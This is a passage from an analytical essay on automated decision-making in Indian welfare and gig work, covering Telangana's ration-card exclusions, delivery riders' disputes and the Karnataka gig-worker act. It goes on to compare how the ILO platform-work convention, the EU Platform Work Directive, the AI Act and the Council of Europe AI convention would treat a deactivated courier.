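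The same person's name and address often look different from one database to the next, so the software has to estimate which records belong together. Computer scientists call this entity resolution. One simple method counts the words that two names share. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in the two names, their similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Bee's husband, a rickshaw puller, was called Syed Ali, and the car belonged to Syed Hyder Ali. The names share two of three different words, which gives a similarity of about 0.67. If the system treated anything above 0.6 as a match, it would wrongly record him as the car's owner. A threshold of 0.7 would have prevented this error, but it would also miss a real car owner who left out his middle name when he applied for cheap rice. Posidex's actual method is secret and also uses addresses and machine learning, but every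 such method has to balance false matches against missed ones. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, told the reporters that governments have a reason to accept more false matches, because the system has to find enough fraud to justify its cost.

Officials could overrule the software, but only if they supplied reasons and evidence. Bee had to prove her case herself, and with help from ASEEM, a local charity, she found the car's registration number and its real owner. The officials admitted the mistake but then refused her again, saying her family's income was too high. The reporters found that this was also wrong.

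Another applicant, Maher Bee, was also rejected because of a car, although polio has left her husband unable to drive. She now buys the scheme's rice from dealers who divert it and charge her 10 rupees a kilo instead of three. Samagra Vedika was meant to stop subsidies from going to people who aren't entitled to them, but it doesn't check the dealers, only the families.

### How many families lost food by mistake

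Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards without notice between 2014 and 2019. The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) attributes about 2 million deletions to the Samagra Vedika technology. That is probably too many, because the official count starts two years before the food scheme adopted the technology, and some of the families were ineligible.

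In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check the about 1.9 million cancelled cards by visiting the families. The state received 491,899 applications. By July it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5%.

The investigation treats 7.5% as the lowest possible error rate, but families who applied for a new check may have been more likely than others to have a good case. If 7.5% of all applications deserved approval, about 37,000 families had wrongly lost their cards, or 2% of the cancellations. If 7.5% of the families who never applied had also wrongly lost theirs, the total would be about 143,000. The new checks could be wrong too, as Bee's second refusal was. The state had said that the software linked a car or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases and that it had corrected most of these errors, but it published no data to test this.

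### A mistake, a right or official power

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in Telangana's IT department, told Al Jazeera that the earlier in-person checks were "opaque and misused and led to corruption", while Samagra Vedika was transparent and accountable. His argument uses the domination frame to defend software. A family at the mercy of a corrupt local official might well prefer a rule that the official can't bend. But the state refused to release the source code, on the grounds that Posidex had rights over it, so families could not inspect the new rule either.

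SQ Masood, the ASEEM activist who took the case to the Supreme Court, sees the same change as a loss of accountability. He said people used to be able to get answers from local officials, but "now the officials just don't know". Amnesty International's (2024) objection is also mainly about power. It describes such systems as opaque and operating in a "regulatory vacuum".

The Supreme Court judges called basic nutrition through the ration system a statutory right, according to The Hindu's *Supreme Court slams Telangana for ‘en masse’ cancellation*, and learned that the state had given families no notice or hearing. The families' lawyer blamed a computer algorithm, The News Minute reports, and the judges said the state should have been more cautious. They ordered home visits but did not require the state to publish or stop using the software. In November 2023 the Telangana High Court found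 that Maher Bee was eligible for a card but would have to wait until the state next issued new ones.

In this description, which might be called the exclusion frame, the harm is that people don't receive what the law says they are owed. The remedy is to provide it, so a family's complaint is resolved when its rice arrives, even if the family still can't find out how the software works. The frame covers both false matches and families that never managed to apply. Ranjan used the same vocabulary when he said that every state tries to minimise "inclusion errors and exclusion errors".

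News reports mostly describe the harm as a mistake. The South First writes that the algorithm "went wrong". The Reporters' Collective, whose journalists worked on the investigation, also found that a database in the northern state of Haryana had listed thousands of living people as dead, so they lost their pensions. But the group criticised Telangana for not correcting profiles it knew were faulty, much as critics of the Dutch benefits scandal blamed officials who ignored warnings.

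"If we had money to buy a car, why would we live like this?" Bismillah Bee asked, adding that nobody had come to look at her house. She wanted an official to see that she was poor, which would have corrected the error and given her someone to argue with. Activists helped reporters find families like hers, so the few remarks quoted can't show how most claimants would describe the problem.

### Partners and executives

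Two apps, Swiggy and Zomato, dominate food delivery in India. Singh, Garcia and Lindtner studied how both apps manage their riders in *Old Logics, New Technologies* (2023). Singh interviewed 13 men in Hindi over WhatsApp between May and August 2020 and kept in touch with nine of them until December. Nine of the 13 worked in the central Indian city of Bhopal, where a small labour collective helped her find interviewees. The researchers also analysed 82 English-language articles from April and May 2020 in *Outlook India*, *The Economic Times* and *Livemint*.

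Swiggy calls its riders "delivery executives" and Zomato calls them "delivery partners". During the first months of the pandemic, Zomato changed the rider's icon on the customer's map into a superhero with a red cape. Singh and colleagues argue that the job titles help the companies avoid labour law and make riders feel part of a technology firm. One rider liked being called an essential worker but thought Zomato did the bare minimum for riders' safety.

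Swiggy then cut riders' basic pay from 35 rupees an order to 15 in the summer of 2020. Before bonuses, a rider now needed 24 orders to earn the 350 rupees that ten had paid. Riders across the country went on strike, but returned to work after about a week, when they found the platforms were blocking protesters' accounts.

Zomato had by then put newer riders on a lower rate than experienced ones, and the experienced riders suspected that the app offered orders to the lower-paid riders first. They tested this by waiting outside restaurants next to lower-paid riders, who seemed to get orders first. The test wasn't conclusive, because some experienced riders got nothing even when they waited alone, and orders had fallen after Zomato withdrew discounts for customers.

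One rider attributed the pattern to the company's "profit-making motives", accusing Zomato of deliberately designing the software to save money at his expense. Singh added order allocation to her questions only after the first two riders she interviewed brought it up themselves. Their unprompted concern contrasts with the weaker reaction to opaque algorithms among Ehret's Indian volunteers, but unlike the volunteers, these riders were losing orders.

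Some riders didn't blame the company. One thought that Zomato had cut the rates of colleagues who didn't log on enough, and another said the company had never forced him to work long hours. Their earlier jobs in shops, workshops and call centres had paid badly and been strictly supervised, so app work could look like an improvement.

The study may still overstate how much riders think about software, because the labour collective hoped the research would expose problems with the apps' design. Some riders also feared that Singh worked for a platform, which would have made them more guarded. The news sample ended on 31 May, before the strikes, so it includes no coverage of them.

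### Ten-minute delivery

A more recent dispute is about grocery delivery. Blinkit, Zepto and Swiggy Instamart, which keep stock in small warehouses close to customers, promised delivery in ten minutes. Unions said the promise put riders in danger, and some called strikes for late December 2025. Deepinder Goyal, the founder of Zomato, whose parent company owns Blinkit, replied that the nearby warehouses made the fast delivery possible. He said riders covered less than two kilometres in about eight minutes, an average of roughly 15 km/h. China's new standard recommends the same speed, though some trips may be much more rushed than the average.

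After months of unrest among riders, the platforms assured the national government that they would drop the standard ten-minute delivery promise, according to Hindustan Times' *Why govt asked Blinkit, Zepto, other quick-commerce platforms to step back* (2026). This changes what the companies tell customers, but not necessarily how their software assigns orders or rates riders. Chinese regulators, by contrast, dealt with the data and assumed speeds used to set delivery deadlines.

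### From the Supreme Court to Karnataka

The main legal campaign by Indian platform workers has been for social security. In 2021 the Indian Federation of App-Based Transport Workers (IFAT) petitioned the Supreme Court on behalf of people working through Ola, Uber, Swiggy and Zomato. It argued that the platforms were really employers, but it mainly sought access to state benefits, by asking the court to recognise drivers and couriers as "unorganised workers" under a 2008 law. That category also covers the self-employed.

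Parliament has since replaced that law with the Code on Social Security, which took effect in November 2025. The Code defines gig workers as people who earn outside a traditional employment relationship and allows the government to create benefits for them. Some states have passed their own laws, starting with Rajasthan in 2023. Karnataka followed in 2025.

*The Karnataka Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Act, 2025* (Karnataka State Legislature, 2025) covers automated systems, termination and income security as well as welfare. Platforms must tell workers how automated monitoring and decisions affect their working conditions, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Karnataka Platform based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Bill, 2025*. They must also give 14 days' notice of contract changes and recognise workers' right to refuse tasks, according to the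 law firm JSA (2025). The act would have given Swiggy's riders two weeks' warning of the 2020 pay cut, though it might not have prevented the cut.

| | National Code | Karnataka's act |
|---|---|---|
| What platforms pay | 1–2% of annual revenue, up to 5% of what they pay workers | 1–5% of the worker's pay for each job |
| Duty to explain software | No | Yes |
| Position in November 2026 | A board exists, but no benefits scheme or contribution rate | In force, but under challenge in court |

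In June 2026 an industry association, Zomato's parent company, Swiggy, Zepto and two other firms asked the Karnataka High Court to strike the act down. Siddesh reports in *Swiggy, Zepto, others move Karnataka High Court challenging Gig Workers Welfare Act* that they argued the national Code already covers the subject, so a state can't add a conflicting system. They also challenged orders to set up internal committees to hear workers' disputes.

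The cost per order is modest. Suppose a delivery brings the platform 100 rupees in revenue and the rider 40. The highest possible charge would be 2 rupees under the Code and another 2 under Karnataka's act. But the burden depends on the type of business. A ride-hailing firm that passes most of the fare to its drivers pays much more if the charge is based on drivers' pay than if it is based on the firm's own revenue. Business Standard's *Turnover-linked levy could be fairer for gig workers than payouts* (2026) warns that charging by transaction could spread the burden very unevenly.

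On 3 July the judge refused to suspend the act. Siddesh reports in *Gig Workers Act* that he ordered the companies to deposit the fee with the court, remarking that the money was "not being demanded by the State as a charity". In return, the state may not take coercive steps against them for now. Uber brought its own challenge later that month and got the same protection, Siddesh reports in *Uber moves Karnataka High Court challenging Gig Workers Act*. The duty to explain software therefore remains law, but the state has little power to enforce it against the largest platforms until the court decides.

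### Why registration matters more than employment status

By most estimates, around nine in ten Indian workers are informal, meaning that they have no social insurance or legal protection through their jobs. Many do have an employer, such as a shop or workshop, that doesn't provide these things. A courier who becomes an employee in Spain can expect paid holidays and a pension, but one in India might still have to fight for them, and has probably had jobs where being an employee brought neither.

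India has an older model for such workers. Since 1996, builders have paid a levy of 1–2% of construction costs to welfare boards, which register labourers and pay them benefits whichever contractor they work for. Registration suits both labourers who change sites every few weeks and riders who switch between Swiggy and Zomato. The gig-work laws extend this model to apps.

In a September 2026 survey of 1,000 platform workers in ten cities, reported in Business Standard's *For gig and platform workers, welfare promises remain a distant reality* (2026), 62% had no health insurance and 44% had no accident insurance. Two labour groups ran the survey, so the sample may lean towards workers with complaints. A 25-year-old home-services worker in Delhi complained to the newspaper that her platform's insurance was hard to claim and depended partly on her performance metrics.

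Some unions want more than registration. *The Karnataka Platform based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Act, 2025*, a commentary by the trade union federation AICCTU, criticises the law in its title with the phrase "Precarity Unaddressed!"

The national government appointed its social security board in October 2026, with the labour minister as chair, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre notifies social security board for gig, platform and unorganised workers* (2026). Under rules the government has already issued, workers qualify for benefits after 90 days with one platform in a financial year, or 120 days across several. Nitesh Kumar Das, an organiser at one of the groups behind the survey, wants basic insurance to start on the day a worker registers, because an accident can happen in the first week.

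The platforms have no shared record of who worked when, so someone will have to link their files. Suppose a rider works 60 days for Zomato and 65 for Swiggy. The total of 125 days is enough, but if the companies spell the rider's name differently and the system fails to match the records, it will count the rider as two people, each with fewer than 90 days. The rider would then lose insurance through the opposite of the error in Telangana, where families lost food because software joined records that belonged to different people. Shaik Salauddin, IFAT's general secretary, wants no exclusions based on income or poverty status, which would at least avoid the kind of screening that Samagra Vedika does.

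### What English-language sources leave out

Only a minority of Indians speak English, but it is the language of the higher courts, much of the business press and most academic research on the gig economy. English-language sources probably make legal arguments and algorithms look more prominent than they are in everyday complaints. The Telangana investigation had support from a Pulitzer Center programme on AI accountability, so its reporters were looking for harm done by software. Singh interviewed riders in Hindi, but her news sample is from national English-language papers with an interest in business.

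Hindi news doesn't necessarily take the workers' point of view. *Karnataka Gig Workers Act* (राज, 2026), in *Business Standard*'s Hindi edition, leads with the companies' complaint that the law would double their burden of rules and costs. Punjab Kesari's *Blinkit से लेकर Zepto तक* (2026) explains how groceries arrive so fast and opens with how easy shopping has become. Action by food inspectors, not a strike by riders, prompted the article.

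Claimants who speak for themselves often don't mention software. People's Archive of Rural India describes a vegetable vendor in Andhra Pradesh who lost his rations in 2016 after linking his ration card to Aadhaar, the national biometric identity number. His photograph had appeared on someone else's card more than 250 kilometres away. At a public meeting he asked officials, "Why am I not getting my rice from the ration shop?" A researcher could classify his question as a complaint about a mistake, a denied right or an unaccountable office, but the vendor may not have distinguished between them.

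## International rules and the harms they recognise

Unlike the vegetable vendor in Andhra Pradesh who complained about lost rations, people who write international rules have to decide what kind of wrong they are addressing, because a rule has to specify who owes what to whom. Since 2024, governments have adopted four instruments that cover some of the decisions described so far: the ILO's convention on platform work, the EU's Platform Work Directive, the EU AI Act, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights.

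To see how the international rules differ, suppose a courier loses her account because she was late nine times and the platform's limit is eight. Her contract calls her self-employed, and she usually earned €80 a day.

### A treaty for platform workers

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention No. 193, covers both employees and self-employed people who work through digital labour platforms, whether online or on the street. Estimates of their number range from 154 million to 435 million, according to Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* (2026). A government that faces substantial special problems can exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers, but must give its reasons.

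The convention does not cover automated decisions outside platform work, so it does not protect welfare claimants or warehouse workers whose shifts are set by software. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* points out that people under similar automated control may therefore have different safeguards depending on whether they work through a platform.

Three articles deal with automated systems. Under Article 13, platforms must tell workers and their representatives, before the work starts, that they use such systems to monitor, evaluate or make decisions, and how far the systems affect working conditions or access to work. Platforms don't have to disclose the formula. Article 14 requires governments to ensure "responsible use" of the systems, consistent with basic labour rights such as freedom of association and a safe workplace.

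Article 15 helps the courier most. She can ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms her working arrangements and access to work. She can also ask for a review, "as appropriate", of a decision to withhold money she is owed or to suspend or close her account. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in these procedures.

Her explanation would presumably be that she was late nine times and the limit is eight. Even people on the workers' side disagree about whether the review could achieve anything. De Stefano (2026), a law professor who assisted the workers' group during the negotiations, argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that a person must be able to consider her account, examine the facts and reverse the outcome. Sangam Tripathy, an adviser to the Indian drivers' federation IFAT, calls the wording vague in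 Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* and counts the convention's article as a loss for workers. On a narrow reading, the platform could comply by having an employee confirm that she exceeded the limit.

Article 15 also applies only to decisions "generated by an automated decision-making system". If an employee approves each account closure with a click, the platform may argue that a human made the decision, much as Uber did in Amsterdam. According to an analysis of the text on the website Bot Populi, it is uncertain whether workers can challenge decisions that mix automation with human discretion.

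Under Article 17, governments must prohibit account closures based on "discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds". This would help a courier who lost her account for joining a union, but it is less clear that it would help one who lost hers for being late nine times. De Stefano thinks "unlawful" can include arbitrary or manifestly unreasonable closures, because the law often requires parties to a contract to act in good faith. According to Labour Review, the article makes platforms justify their closures, but the text contains no such duty.

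Under Article 9 of the convention, governments must ensure that workers are classified correctly, "guided mainly by the facts", so the label in the courier's contract doesn't decide her status. But the convention doesn't presume that workers are employees, as Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment lawyers, points out in its summary, *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026). If the courier turned out to be an employee, she would be entitled to at least any applicable minimum wage. For the self-employed, governments only have to consider whether to provide something similar.

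The convention is not yet binding. It will come into force twelve months after two countries have registered their ratifications, so in June 2027 at the earliest, and will bind only countries that ratify it. Unions in Mauritius met their labour minister on 7 September 2026 to ask for ratification, according to *Mauritius*, a report by the international union federation BWI.

### What the negotiators weakened

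Governments disagreed from the start about whether a treaty was needed. In March 2023 the ILO's Governing Body debated whether to set standards on platform work or only hold a general discussion. Employers, African countries and some Asian countries wanted the discussion, while workers and European and Latin American countries wanted standards, according to Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *第347回ILO理事会について*. The supporters of standards won the vote. In June 2025 the choice of a binding convention passed by 1,480 votes to 1,064, reports CICOPA's *Is this a giant leap in the making?*, an article by an organisation of cooperatives. (The totals are so large because ILO committees weight votes to give governments, employers and workers equal power.)

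A year later, the finished text passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Opposition had shrunk so much partly because the text had become easier to accept. The table shows some of the changes Labour Review describes.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Employment status | Guided "primarily" by the facts | Guided "mainly" by the facts, "among other elements" |
| Employees' pay | An adequate level | Any applicable minimum wage |
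| Challenging an automated decision | Human review, with a role for workers' organisations | Review with "appropriate human involvement", at the worker's own request |
| Automated systems and union rights | A duty on platforms not to infringe these rights | A duty on governments to ensure responsible use |
| Which country's law applies | The country where the work takes place | "Preferably" that country |

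Tripathy and De Stefano interpret the phrase "among other elements" differently. Some Indian ride-hailing drivers pay their platform a fixed subscription instead of a share of each fare, and Tripathy fears that platforms will cite the subscription as an "element" that makes drivers independent. De Stefano reads the phrase as allowing governments to introduce a presumption of employment. Both readings seem possible, so national parliaments and courts will have to choose between them.

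De Stefano reports that the articles on responsible use, review and deactivation came from closed-door talks between the employers' and workers' spokespersons. In *ILC114* (2026), a closing statement on behalf of its member states, the European Union complained that governments had received the agreement as a "fait accompli". The wording on algorithms therefore mostly reflects a bargain between employers and unions, and is a poor guide to what any government wanted, let alone its public.

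The negotiators also ran out of time to finish a recommendation, a non-binding text that would have given governments more detailed guidance. According to Bot Populi, its draft included several transparency provisions that did not make it into the convention. The convention does require governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. De Stefano argues that this requirement can't justify withholding information workers need to use their rights, but platforms will probably try to use it that way.

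### How countries voted

Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the ILO's annual conference, and each delegate votes separately. The 406 votes in favour therefore came from delegates who often represent opposing interests in the same country.

The United States and New Zealand voted against the convention, Britain and India abstained, and China voted in favour. Japan probably voted in favour too, as Dawn reports. Bot Populi includes Japan among fourteen governments that abstained, but it also lists Australia as abstaining, while Human Rights Watch, which followed the negotiations, lists Australia in favour. None of the three sources names South Korea. Its government was pursuing a basic law for all working people in August 2026, and a public discussion prompted by the convention covered gaps in the existing labour law, according to 헤럴드경제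 미주판, the American edition of a South Korean business newspaper.

Employers largely supported the final text. If fourteen governments abstained and two opposed it, each casting both its votes, then governments account for 32 of the 44 votes that were not in favour, and employers and workers together account for only 12. The Nation (Thailand) reports that employers welcomed the convention's flexibility.

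The governments' reasons differed more than their votes. The US delegate, Lorenzo Riboni, said that "overly rigid rules hinder innovation" and harm the workers they are meant to help. India had argued that countries needed room to develop rules suited to their own labour markets, according to Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India’s labour laws*. The EU's statement welcomed more transparency about "opaque decision-making" and called human review the main way to prevent or correct rights violations. These reasons only partly fit the contrast between European talk of rights and Asian talk of work, because the EU also welcomed the article on employment status and the American objection has little to do with either theme.

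These votes are weak evidence of public opinion. India's government abstained on the convention, but the country's employer and worker delegates both supported it. China's vote in favour doesn't commit it to ratify the convention, which protects freedom of association, and Chinese police have arrested an advocate for riders' rights.

### The EU's rules on platform work

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in October 2024. It addresses many of the same issues as the ILO convention but gives couriers considerably more protection.

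The EU's Platform Work Directive presumes that a courier is an employee when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the courier. Spain's Rider Law was a forerunner of this presumption. The European Commission had proposed five criteria for the whole EU, such as whether the platform sets pay or restricts a worker's freedom to refuse tasks. Meeting any two would have triggered the presumption. Governments could not agree on the criteria, and the final directive refers to direction and control as each country's law defines them, taking account of EU case law. Dutch and Spanish judges could therefore still reach different conclusions about similar couriers.

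The rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while those workers are not working or offering to work. They also may not use personal data to predict whether someone will join a union, or to infer their migration status or health. The Italian regulator's objection that Foodinho shared riders' locations outside working time would fit these limits well.

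The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give the courier written reasons by the day the closure takes effect and name a contact person with the authority to discuss it. She can then ask for a review, and the platform must give her a reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her.

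These rights apply to decisions that software takes "or supports". A driver would therefore still have a right to an explanation even if staff had reviewed the software's fraud signals, as Uber argued in Amsterdam. This broader coverage matters even more if the EU loosens Article 22 of the GDPR, as the Commission has proposed.

The reply deadline limits the delay but does not pay for it. If the courier works five days a week and waits the full two weeks, she loses

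$$10 \times 80 = 800 \text{ euros}$$

If the platform decides it had the right to enforce its limit of eight late deliveries, the courier gets neither the €800 nor her account back. The directive entitles her to reasons and a hearing, but it sets no general standard for how many late deliveries justify closing an account. It also sets no rate of pay. If she is an employee, though, she gains whatever minimum wage, sick pay and protection against dismissal her country gives employees. For many couriers, these protections may be worth more than the rules on algorithms.

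Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four met the deadline. In the other 23, the courier generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. There are other routes, but none is a quick way to reopen an account. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she might be able to claim damages from the state for failing to act. The Commission can also take governments that missed the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice.

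### AI as a risky product

The EU AI Act of 2024 is built like the EU's safety rules for machines and toys. A company that makes a high-risk system has to assess its risks, check the quality of its data, test its accuracy, keep records and design it so that a person can oversee it. The company then declares that the system meets the rules and puts a CE mark on it, the mark used on electrical goods. High-risk systems include software that allocates tasks based on people's behaviour, monitors their performance or helps decide on dismissals. They also include software that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits.

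This approach fits the error frame best, because much of it is meant to stop faulty or biased systems from reaching the people they could harm. It also goes beyond error by requiring employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and by letting people ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. It doesn't give them a general right to have the decision reviewed or reversed.

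The Act may not help the courier. It covers systems that infer from data how to produce their results, and excludes those that only follow rules written by people, such as "Close the account after more than eight late deliveries". The closure might be covered if a machine-learning model had estimated how long each trip should take. Robodebt's income averaging would probably have been too simple to count, even though it had hundreds of thousands of victims. But the ILO convention and the Platform Work Directive cover automated systems whether or not they learn.

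The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for software used at work or in welfare now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

### AI as a threat to human rights

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, with 46 member states. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. The convention requires governments to ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where an AI system significantly affects human rights, people should get enough information to contest its decisions and an effective way to complain to an authority.

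This is close to the domination frame, and to the Dutch court's reasoning about SyRI, because the concern is whether people can see and challenge the power used on them. But the convention mainly covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other private companies, governments can choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". A parent in a Dutch-style benefits scandal might therefore have a stronger claim than the courier. The convention also creates no court, so both would depend on national law.

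The United States and the United Kingdom signed this convention on the day it opened. Less than two years later, one voted against the ILO convention and the other abstained. The American government had changed in between, which complicates the comparison. Still, a government may find it easier to endorse human rights in general terms than to accept duties towards couriers that unions can quote in a pay dispute.

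The table compares what the four instruments would offer the courier if they were in force in her country and its own law added nothing to them.

| Instrument | Main wrong it recognises | What she would get | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO Convention No. 193 | Work without basic labour protections | A written explanation, some form of review and classification based on facts | A presumption of employment, a clear right to human review and a pay floor if she is self-employed |
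| Platform Work Directive | Hidden employment and unaccountable management | A human decision, written reasons, a reply within two weeks and a presumption of employment | A standard for fair limits and a rate of pay |
| AI Act | Unsafe or biased systems | Possibly an explanation, if the software counts as AI | Review, reinstatement and pay |
| Council of Europe convention | Interference with human rights | Possibly information and a way to complain | Direct duties on the platform and any rule on pay or status |

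No instrument obliges the platform to raise its limit from eight, or to let couriers take part in setting it.

### A common core of procedure

Supporters of common international rules want every country to guarantee workers a few procedural rights, such as notice, reasons and human review, whatever their employment status. Their best argument is that workers in very different legal systems face the same problem. Couriers in Tokyo, drivers in the Netherlands and Zomato riders in Bhopal all suspected that the app was working against them and could not find out whether they were right. A right to an explanation would have been useful to all of them. De Stefano adds that a system too opaque to explain is also impossible to audit or correct.

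Common rules would also help people who work across borders. The drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam mostly worked in Britain, and an online worker may live in one country, use a platform based in another and have a client in a third.

Procedure is easy to imitate. A platform can send every courier the same paragraph of reasons and employ a reviewer who never overrules the software. The Amsterdam appeal judges recognised such a review as symbolic, but only after drivers had found lawyers and waited for years. A common core would need at least a reviewer with the authority to reverse decisions, and published figures on how often that happens. Bot Populi suggests publishing these figures along with rates of deactivation, which would reveal token reviews without exposing the software's code. A low reversal rate could also mean that the original decisions were good, so inspectors would still have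 to examine some cases.

### Leaving the rules to national labour systems

India's case for more flexibility is stronger than Europeans may think. Where most jobs are informal, a rule based on classifying workers as employees or self-employed might lead to years of litigation over a status worth little in practice. India's state laws instead offer registration and benefits. Policy Circle reports that Jharkhand also provides for minimum pay based on a task's time and distance, which is more than the ILO convention requires for the self-employed. In Brazil, most drivers and couriers reject employee status but want more rights.

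This is a good argument against a worldwide presumption of employment, but the ILO convention doesn't contain one. It leaves classification to national systems, allows self-employment, and lets governments implement it through laws, court decisions or collective agreements. India would seem to lose little by guaranteeing a written explanation to someone whose account has been closed. Policy Circle sees no compelling case for ratifying immediately, but warns that abstention shouldn't become an excuse for delay.

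A government might reply that even modest international duties make it harder to change course if they turn out badly. A country that ratifies can't leave until ten years after the convention first comes into force, which is a long time in this industry. But while a government waits, platforms can write their own rules, as Karnataka's dispute with Swiggy and Uber shows, and even a state that does legislate may struggle to enforce its law.

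### Whether procedure changes power or pay

Critics of both approaches doubt that explanations and reviews address what matters most to workers. The courier's situation supports their argument, because even a truthful explanation and a careful review would leave her with no income and no say over the limit. RIPESS (2026), an international network for the solidarity economy, welcomes the ILO convention but describes it as a minimum set of rights within an "extractive business model".

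Pay is an even clearer gap. Article 15's right to review covers money already due to a worker but not the formula that decides how much is due. Dawn cites a 2025 Human Rights Watch survey of American platform workers that found median earnings of $5.12 an hour after expenses, about 30% below the federal minimum wage. A worker on that income may fully understand her payslip and still be unable to pay the rent. Bot Populi notes that pricing, ranking and the allocation of tasks may all escape review. Some of these decisions would still qualify for a written explanation, but an explanation would not in itself bring a worker more orders. As written, China's rules on algorithms go further, since they cover pay and rest.

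The critics are right about the limits of individual procedure, but they may underestimate how useful information is. Whether a courier is an employee often depends on how closely the app controls her, and the app's records are the best evidence of that control. They are also the best evidence of pay. Milan prosecutors needed data on thousands of riders to challenge Glovo's figures.

Information about a platform's automated systems is of little use unless workers have it collectively. The ILO convention entitles workers' organisations to know that a platform uses such systems and how far they affect working conditions, but not to see the underlying data or to be consulted before the platform changes the system. Unions can try to bargain for both, since the convention protects collective bargaining.

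Spain's experience suggests that even a right to know the rules behind an algorithm can go unused when unions have nobody who understands them. The EU directive partly addresses this by requiring platforms to consult employees' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems, and by letting those representatives bring in an expert. Platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for the expert, within reason. An expert could tell the courier's colleagues how many of them would lose their accounts under a limit of eight and how many under a limit of twelve. But the platform doesn't need the representatives' agreement, and this part of the directive covers only employees, so if the courier is genuinely self-employed, the platform doesn't have to consult her or her representatives about the limit.
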